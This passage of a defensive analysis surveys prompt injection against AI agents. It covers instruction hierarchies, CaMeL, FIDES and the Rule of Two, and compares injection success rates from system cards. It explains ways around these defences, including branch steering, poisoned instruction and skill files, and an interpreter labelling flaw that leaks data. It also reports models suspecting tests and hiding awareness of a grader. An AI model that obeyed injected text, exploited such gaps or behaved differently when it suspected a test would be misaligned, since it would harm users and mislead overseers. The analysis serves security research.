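OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule from the first version, published in May 2024, that required the model to treat instructions in quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information by default. Both companies therefore go further than the ranking procedure, and a model that followed either document would not call the hotel the best in town just because the hotel's web page contained an instruction to do so.

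OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the new text with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, the list of risks now has a separate category for manipulation by third parties. OpenAI (2025) had mentioned malicious instructions hidden in a website only as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

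thezvi also contrasts the Spec, which relies on principles and rules of action, with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference could matter most for attacks that the written rules do not foresee. OpenAI's own reason for the October update, in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

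In one of the new examples, an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the agent must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. In a common fraud, a criminal forges an invoice with their own account number. The forged invoice could be under the spending limit, so the agent has to consider what the owner meant by the permission.

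Both documents describe the companies' goals. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. An operator therefore cannot assume that a deployed model treats instructions it finds in documents as the Spec requires.

The rule for documents is also only a default. A user can ask a model to follow the steps in an installation guide, which gives the guide's author some of the user's authority. A user who installs a skill file gives its author some of that authority for a whole category of tasks.

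### What a ranking cannot settle

An instruction hierarchy can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same level. Under OpenAI's rule, the later one replaces the earlier. In an example from the new Spec, a user asks the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with the user first and place the order if they confirm the exception. thezvi would prefer users to be able to bind themselves more firmly.

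The same rule weakens an owner's standing safeguards. If an owner tells an agent never to send money without asking, anyone who can later write at the owner's level can cancel that instruction. The researcher who posed as Chris in *Agents of Chaos* had gained that level of access. A stricter rule, under which the first instruction always won, would stop an impostor from cancelling the safeguard but would also prevent the real owner from changing their mind.

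Pasted text can cause a similar problem without an impostor. If a user copies a manifesto into a chat with no quotation marks or explanation, a stranger's words get the user's level in the ranking. The manifesto also comes after the user's earlier requests, so the model may treat it as replacing them. The rule about quoted text applies only if the model can tell that the text is a quotation.

Training a model to rank its instructions helps least when malicious text is already at a trusted level, as with Grok's altered system prompt. IH-Challenge treats the higher-priority message as legitimate in every conflict, so the training never rewards a model for doubting it. OpenClaw, for example, loads SOUL.md into the system prompt. If an attacker rewrites that file, a model trained to rank the system prompt above later messages would ignore the attacker's emails but follow the attacker's manifesto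 more closely.

Instructions that rank above the poisoned text still limit the damage. In OpenAI's scheme, operators' prompts may not override root-level rules, which only the Spec can set, so an altered shop prompt should not get the model to help with a weapon. Subtler changes can stay within the rules. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), developers may explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, and a model cannot determine whether a slanted political instruction came from the operator or an intruder.

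In October, OpenAI also moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. thezvi regrets the change but reports a Claude model's view that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already authorise. An attacker's text that reaches the user level or higher can now include that authorisation.

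## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. Other defences limit what the model can do after a hijacking. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so an attacker cannot get past them just by finding more persuasive wording.

The main example is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison described CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

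### One request, step by step

In an example request from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. An ordinary agent would read the notes and send the document to the attacker. It might also follow other instructions in the notes, such as one to forward the user's inbox.

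In CaMeL, a privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It reads the user's request but not the notes. The program would look something like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
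send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The program is complete before any software opens the notes, so an order in the notes to forward the inbox cannot add a step.

The program then passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, here an email address. Text hidden in the notes can still determine which address the model returns. Under Willison's original pattern, the program would send the document to that address. Willison learned of this flaw from the CaMeL paper.

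CaMeL fixes this flaw with its own interpreter, which runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Other people can edit the notes, so the interpreter treats them and everything derived from them, including `address`, as untrusted.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy always allows the agent to read the notes, but it allows emails only to trusted recipients, such as addresses the user has already approved. The attacker's address fails this check, so the software asks the user whether to go ahead. A policy can also block the agent from sending the document to anyone who does not already have permission to read it.

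The labels show where the address came from but not whether it is correct. The user would get the same question if the notes were unaltered but Bob's address was new to the system. The attacker could also change the document's name in the notes, and these rules would not stop Bob from receiving the wrong document if he had permission to read both.

### What the protection costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments. It combines these tasks with injected instructions to make 629 attack cases. The CaMeL paper described its approach as effectively solving this benchmark. In 2026 several other teams ran CaMeL with its policies enabled, and it completed roughly half as many tasks as the systems they compared it with. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

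| Study | Tasks | Compared with | Comparison system (%) | CaMeL with policies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* (2026), one of three agents | All four environments | Undefended agent | 87.0 | 40.4 |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | All four environments | The study's own defence | 60.8 | 29.9 |
| Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, GPT-5.2 | Banking only | CaMeL without policies | 66.7 | 37.5 |
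| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking only | CaMeL without policies | 70.8 | 37.5 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in these tests. In *Kairos*, attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time against the undefended agent and 0.4% against CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*, none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

All three studies propose competing designs, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL. Its results also depend on whether the privileged model is told the format of each tool's output, because it has to write code that handles the output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that developers can add it once for each set of tools.

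Results also depend on the model. *MetaPermit* (2026), which ran CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, counted 5,581 cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and ended with a text message. An agent that stops this early is counted as resisting the attack, even though it may never have reached it.

Garby and colleagues also measured how much protection comes from the fixed plan alone. With the policies switched off, CaMeL resisted 239 of 240 completed attack runs on GPT-5.2 and 378 of 382 on MiMo-v2.5. Switching the policies on stopped the remaining five attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. The study covers only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, so the 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 points.

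The choice of attacks favours the fixed plan, so the results may understate how much policies help. In 97 of the 144 banking attack cases, the attacker needs an action that the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of transactions. Policies matter more in the other 47, where the plan already contains a suitable action and the attacker only has to change a detail, such as the recipient. Real attackers who knew that the plan was fixed would concentrate on such cases.

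### Ways around a fixed plan

A fixed plan is harder to write for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write one plan covering everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

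An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, most plans for using the web include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help because the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious page. The researchers therefore tried cross-checks instead, such as asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but their attacks showed that these checks can fail too.

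The interpreter can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes its value. A program can start with a public variable set to "rich" and change it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the variable keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then email that value to anyone. An attacker would have to get this code into the plan, which CaMeL normally prevents by keeping untrusted text away from the privileged model.

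### Three related approaches

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents the first of these approaches, a set of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Useful tasks it rules out |
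|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Actions outside a fixed list, and feeding results back to the model | Requests the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | Changing the list of actions after reading outside data | Tasks in which one result decides the next step |
| Map-reduce | Passing unchecked text from the model that reads a document to the one that acts | Tasks that developers cannot divide by document |
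| Dual LLM | Letting the planning model read outside text | Tasks in which the planner must understand the text to choose a step |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL's design) | Changing the program after reading outside data | Tasks whose steps depend on instructions in a document |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's message in the context window while the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the exact wording of the message |

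Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at worst get itself sent to accounts. A recruiter could use the same pattern to screen CVs, so that a hidden line in one CV could affect only that applicant's rating. But the applicant could still get a better rating this way, so the pattern does not stop hidden instructions in essays and job applications.

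Information-flow control, the second approach, also attaches labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent that, unlike CaMeL, plans one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model unless the model requests it. Once the model has seen the text, the software treats the whole context window as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as payments. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An operator can choose to accept the answer because a yes or no gives the attacker very little influence.

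Confidentiality labels list who may read a piece of data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an assistant answering a user's email. One message from a colleague, Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not allowed to see them. Only the user may read both messages, so the software will not let the assistant send Marco a reply based on them without approval. This prevents a leak even when nobody is attacking.

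Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, no policy-violating attack succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
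| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed some of the tasks that an ordinary agent could no longer complete under the checks, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the necessary actions and GPT-4o struggled with the hidden text. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the travel figure to 68%. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it describes, and the policies are designed to block these.

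Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of the three approaches and needs no labels. Unless a person supervises it, an agent may have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three. To work unattended, it would have to give one up, for example by reading mail only from trusted senders.

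The rule forbids much of what people want from a personal agent, and Meta acknowledges that background tasks are hard to fit within it. The rule also does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply.

### Deployments in 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report contains a hidden instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. The agent may open the file, but FIDES then labels the session private and blocks the comment. A developer can have FIDES ask a person instead.

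Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The labels are off by default and cover only selected GitHub tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its service can add labels to the files and issues it returns.

Microsoft's announcements describe the drawbacks of these features but don't include measurements. The closest figures are the AgentDojo results that Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published for the research version of FIDES. Hiding untrusted text requires a second model call, and the main model then works from summaries. Every tool call takes some extra processing. Developers have to label each source of data, and the software treats any unlabeled source as trusted and public.

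### When the plan comes from a poisoned file

These systems all depend on knowing which text to trust. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot alter the system prompt or tool descriptions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, make the same assumption and point out that CaMeL does too. CaMeL's near-zero attack success rates therefore do not apply to a poisoned instruction document.

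An OpenClaw agent's USER.md file might list an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. If someone added CaMeL to this agent and kept the file in the system prompt, the privileged model would read the address as part of its own instructions. When the owner asked for a backup, the model would write the address into its program. The interpreter would trust the address because it came from the program, so the upload would pass a policy check that would have blocked it if the address had come from meeting notes.

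The operator could label the file untrusted, but then the agent could not safely use it for planning, and under the stricter policies every consequential action would then need approval from the start of the session. A skill file has the same problem because, as Skill-Inject showed, its instructions are the reason the user installed it. GitHub's server can make matters worse because it labels files from private repositories as trusted, including a malicious skill that an employee has copied into the company's private repository.

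A user can also create this problem with an ordinary request to act on a file's contents. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file's contents. Garby and colleagues let their agent endorse untrusted data, meaning mark it as trusted, when a task required it. Only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded, both on this task. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but could not complete the legitimate task either. Another task told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, and its privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. With CaMeL's policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

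The Rule of Two has a similar gap because it counts properties within a single session. An agent might read web pages in one session, with no access to private data but with permission to save notes. In the next session, it might load those notes as its own memory and work on the owner's accounts without reading anything from outside. Each session follows the rule, but an attacker's text from the web pages still reaches the owner's accounts unless the software records that the notes came from untrusted pages.

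### Limits that apply to any plan

An operator can limit what an agent does even when its instructions are poisoned, as long as the limits do not depend on those instructions. The most reliable method is least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its job requires. A shop's assistant, for example, should be able to see only the logged-in customer's orders. In the backup example, a fixed list of approved servers, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would block the upload. Software enforces these limits whatever the model has read, unlike the pre-action checklist for OpenClaw, which was only text for the model to follow.

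According to Sophos, a security company, a program called nono uses the operating system to enforce a list of what an agent may access, and the model cannot override it. Such limits cannot stop an agent from misusing access it needs. An agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so an operator should also cap the amounts and restrict who can receive them.

The operator can require a person to confirm irreversible actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that this is hard to do well over a voice interface, and that an attacker can hide stolen data in invisible characters that even a careful reader would miss. Information-flow control can reduce the number of confirmation requests, which makes people less likely to start approving everything. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues counted an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark for an agent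 that asked before every consequential action, and 18.8 for FIDES, which uses information-flow control. Their own agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse an email once instead of approving each of ten tasks listed in it. But a user who endorses the email without reading it also approves anything an attacker has added.

The software asks for fewer confirmations because it skips actions it considers trusted, which include any that a poisoned instruction document has put into the plan. Large payments, deletions and messages to new recipients should therefore need confirmation even when they are labeled trusted. The confirmation request should show the exact address or amount from the tool call, since a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

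Verifying who wrote a file can stop poisoned text from reaching the plan. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have influenced a piece of data. The software could load a file into the system prompt only if the owner were the only person listed. Unlike a signature, this would still work for files that the agent also edits. If the agent updated USER.md after reading a stranger's email, the software would add the stranger to the list and stop loading the file until the owner had checked the change. Meta suggests a similar filter that would let coding agents read only material from approved authors, with people reviewing anything it wrongly excludes. The owner of a personal agent would have to do that review too, and an agent that constantly learns from email and web pages would create a lot of review work.

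## What developers' published tests measure

How much an operator needs such limits depends partly on how often attackers can hijack the model. The main public figures are in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests. Anthropic's cards are the most useful because they separate results by surface (the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code project, a desktop or a web browser). They also give results for attackers who try more than once.

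The injection tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, cover only indirect injection, so a low attack success rate does not show that the model would resist an altered system prompt or a poisoned SOUL.md.

### The Gray Swan test

Gray Swan is a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. It built a benchmark of indirect injections with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Anthropic adopted the benchmark in 2026 to replace an older one on which Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases.

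Competitors looked for attacks in 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or calls other tools. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well, meaning they worked on several models. Such attacks are more likely to work on a model nobody has attacked yet, because an attack that works on only one model may exploit a quirk of that model.

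This is a static test built from attacks on models from early 2026, so all fifteen attempts use ready-made attacks. Anthropic notes that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because competitors attacked that model when creating the list of attacks.

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, these rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark was the most resistant, with a 15-attempt success rate of 16.5%, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

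Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through the public interfaces that customers use, which may include safeguards that Anthropic could not see. This difference can only have helped the other companies' models, so it does not explain Anthropic's lead. The small number of successful attacks separating the best models is a better reason for caution. If each attack ran once, 0.2% of 1,130 would be about two successes and 0.5% about six.

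### From one attempt to many

Readers can check the formula for the k-attempt success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k, against the measurements in the cards. The table includes two older results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that model's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in late 2025. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card for attacks on an agent that operated a graphical interface and had no safeguards.

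| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Number of attempts | Formula (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5 | 15 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1 | 15 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 10 | 38.2 | 33.6 |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7 | 100 | 99.2 | 63 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8 | 200 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

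The formula is too high in every row, and there is a mathematical reason. If an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability p_i, the share of scenarios that k attempts break is the average of

1 − (1 − p_i)^k

over all the scenarios. As p_i grows, this quantity climbs quickly and then levels off near 1, because further successes in a broken scenario add nothing. Its average over unequal scenarios therefore cannot exceed its value at the average p. The formula gives a ceiling, and the measured rate falls further below it the more the scenarios differ.

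The gap for Opus 5 is small and partly due to rounding, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2%. The gap for Opus 4.6 is far too large for rounding to explain. The measured 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of computer use have 14 scenarios, so the model apparently resisted all 200 attempts in three scenarios. The single-attempt rate in the other 11 would then average about 23%, enough to make failure nearly certain over 200 attempts.

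After many attempts, the success rate therefore approaches the share of scenarios that an attacker can break at all. The single-attempt rate also depends on how easily each scenario breaks. An operator whose product resembles one of the 11 scenarios faces a much higher risk over time than the 17.8% single-attempt rate suggests, while one whose product resembles the other three faces a much lower risk.

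### Attackers that learn

Anthropic also tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through trial and error and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. It tests browser use in 129 of its own environments, which contain attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts at each. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

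| Surface | Successful attempts (%) | Scenarios the formula predicts broken (%) | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56 | 67 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54 | 66 | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70 | 31 | 11 of 129 (8.5%) | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in the coding and computer-use tests, but the successes were distributed very differently across scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. The roughly 45 coding successes were spread over 13 scenarios. A developer could investigate the one weak computer-use scenario and perhaps fix it. The coding failures look more like a low background risk present in many scenarios.

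The last column covers two kinds of safeguards. Prompt injection probes inspect tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode, which Anthropic used in the browser test, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both, though each can fail. On Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not offer in its consumer app, probes lowered the success rate of attack attempts in coding tests only slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The attacker broke 11 scenarios with the probes on and 8 with them off, a difference that is probably due to chance.

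The results also depend on settings. Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in coding, where the attempt rate was 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without it, but less safe in the browser, where the rate was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it. An operator needs the row that matches its own product and settings, because no average over the table describes any real deployment.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the exact deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. In the coding test, however, Shade attacked Opus 5 after learning on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better.

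### The same model on different surfaces

Results for Opus 4.6 show how misleading a single figure can be. According to VentureBeat, the model's system card reports that it resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards.

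The gap had narrowed by autumn but not closed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported in October that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, where its remaining weakness was mostly in operating graphical interfaces.

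*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) compared browser attacks with skill-file attacks on the same two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For the browser attacks, Saban built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email client, and placed handwritten versions of techniques from earlier papers in pop-ups, hidden text and other parts of the pages. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step tasks worked, after Saban excluded a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page, so the resistance must come from its training.

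In the coding tests, the agents loaded handwritten malicious skill files and then worked on ordinary programming tasks. The attacks were designed to make the agents send out code or passwords.

| Model | Browser attacks that worked | Skill attacks that worked, best method | Skill attacks that worked, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140, both models together | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 |
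| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140, both models together | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 |

The 33.3% average for Sonnet combines three methods. One worked every time, so the other two must have failed in all 80 of their runs. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable more broadly, with an average of 66.8% over six methods.

Saban concludes that safety training has concentrated on browsers, which researchers attack often, and has neglected skill files. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in other ways. A skill that the user has installed carries more authority than a pop-up on a banking site. The scoring also differed, since the browser test looked for planted markers in the agent's actions, while a language model judged the coding transcripts. Part of the gap would probably remain even if developers trained equally hard on both browsers and skill files.

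The 0% success rate on browser agents was also measured with handwritten attacks. Earlier papers reported rates of 42% to 98%, and Saban attributes most of the difference to text that an automated attacker had optimised. Four of the six papers Saban checked tested a model that is no longer available and did not release the optimised text, so nobody can repeat their headline results. Saban did run a limited automated attacker, which failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and starting text. Citations of the old 98% or the new 0% should name the attacker, the attack method and the model tested.

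Newer models have not always been safer than older ones. According to Anthropic figures cited by Saban, browser attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% on its successor, Sonnet 4.6. But in the July card, browser attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8, 29.7% on Mythos 5, and 0.93% on the smaller Sonnet 5. These last three figures come from the same test, so a change in the test cannot explain the gap.

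Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that, in coding and computer-use tests run without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users least often of the models compared. Resisting untrusted text and refusing a harmful instruction from a trusted source are separate abilities, and an attacker who has rewritten an instruction document benefits from a weakness in the second.

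### OpenAI, Google and the outside testers

OpenAI divides its results by who wrote the hostile text. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported from the company's October figures that the model withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, and about one indirect attack in 35.

OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate and Opus 5's 0.2% are not directly comparable, so they are not evidence that Claude is 14 times safer. The two companies used different attacks, and OpenAI's figure does not separate surfaces or numbers of attempts.

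The clearest figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from outside the company. In December, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time on Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% on Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5 in July because the tracker uses a second version of the injection benchmark.

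Models whose weights anyone can download did far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way 94.3% of the time, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. Since the formula gives an upper limit, Nemotron's average rate for a single attempt must be at least 17%. Companies that host such models have to add their own safeguards, and so do owners of personal agents like Ash, which ran on an earlier Kimi model.

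Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, although Nvidia's own model evidently received no special treatment. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. That fits the experiments on submitted documents, where text that seemed to belong in the document worked better than blunt orders.

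The same model can look more or less secure depending on which attacks are used to test it. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. In November the company described it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's later 2.5% result made that claim out of date, but a tester who had used only the other benchmarks PromptArmor had in mind would have recorded no successful attacks.

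### Models that suspect a test

All these figures are a guide to real use only if models behave the same way in tests, and that is becoming less safe to assume. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

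A model can easily recognise an injection test if the websites look artificial and every page contains an attack. It may then ignore the hostile text because it is in a test, and take less care on a real page. It could also obey the text because it believes no real person's money is at stake. This problem is less likely to have distorted the July figures for Opus 5, because that model voiced suspicions of being tested less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. But when Anthropic examined Opus 5's internal activity, it found cases in which the model was aware of a grader without saying so.

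### Is injection through the browser solved?

After the July result of no successes in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article says the result holds only with auto mode on, and that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without it. OpenAI had taken the opposite position in December 2025, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved" in a post on protecting the Atlas browser, which Saban quotes.

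The best argument that injection is "solved" is how far and how fast attack success rates have fallen. Without safeguards, successful attempts in the same browser test fell from 31.5% to 3.7% in one model generation. The test environments had never appeared in training, Anthropic chose them so that the model always saw the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had succeeded. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. Attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without it. On this view, injection is becoming a problem like spam or bank fraud, where nobody expects perfect controls, and layers of imperfect checks can keep it rare.

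Even if those numbers are accurate, Willison's doubt from 2022 still applies, because neither auto mode nor better training separates instructions from data inside the model. The probes and the action classifier are also learned systems, and an attacker can search for inputs that each one misclassifies. A result of zero therefore covers only the attacks that testers tried. The browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario, compared with 200 for coding and computer use. Even for the attacks tried, zero successes in 129 is consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. The injection tables also don't show how many legitimate actions auto mode blocks to achieve these results.

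An episode from August supports the sceptics. An outside firm had tested auto mode in Claude Code for Anthropic, running 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries, using an attack that never told the model to do anything harmful. Claude Code is a different product from the browser agent, so this does not overturn the browser result, but it does show that the same kind of safeguard can block every attack in a developer's commissioned test and still fail against a skilled attacker.

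If browser injection is solved in practice, outsiders who know how auto mode works will rarely get past it, attacks' success rate will stay near zero on later models, and confirmed hijackings of browser agents with auto mode on will stay rare as more people use them. If the sceptics are right, new kinds of attack will keep succeeding at high rates until developers train against them, and each new attack surface will be vulnerable at first, as skill files were.

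So far the evidence suggests that models are getting harder to hijack, but not that any defence can be guaranteed. The most informative test would be an open competition, with prizes, against the live product with its safeguards on. Earlier Anthropic cards included a bounty of this kind on the newest model, but Anthropic was still setting one up when it published the Opus 5 card. When OpenAI launched Atlas in 2025, Willison objected most to the lack of detail about how the company was dealing with prompt injection. Without such detail, outsiders have little to test a claim against.

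## Testing one deployment, step by step

A system card describes the developer's test scenarios, so an operator has to test its own product. Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances has an agent that answers customers by chat and email. Its system prompt contains a 20-page rules document. The agent can look up orders, send email and issue refunds, and it keeps notes on each customer that it rereads in later conversations. The shop and its results are fictional.

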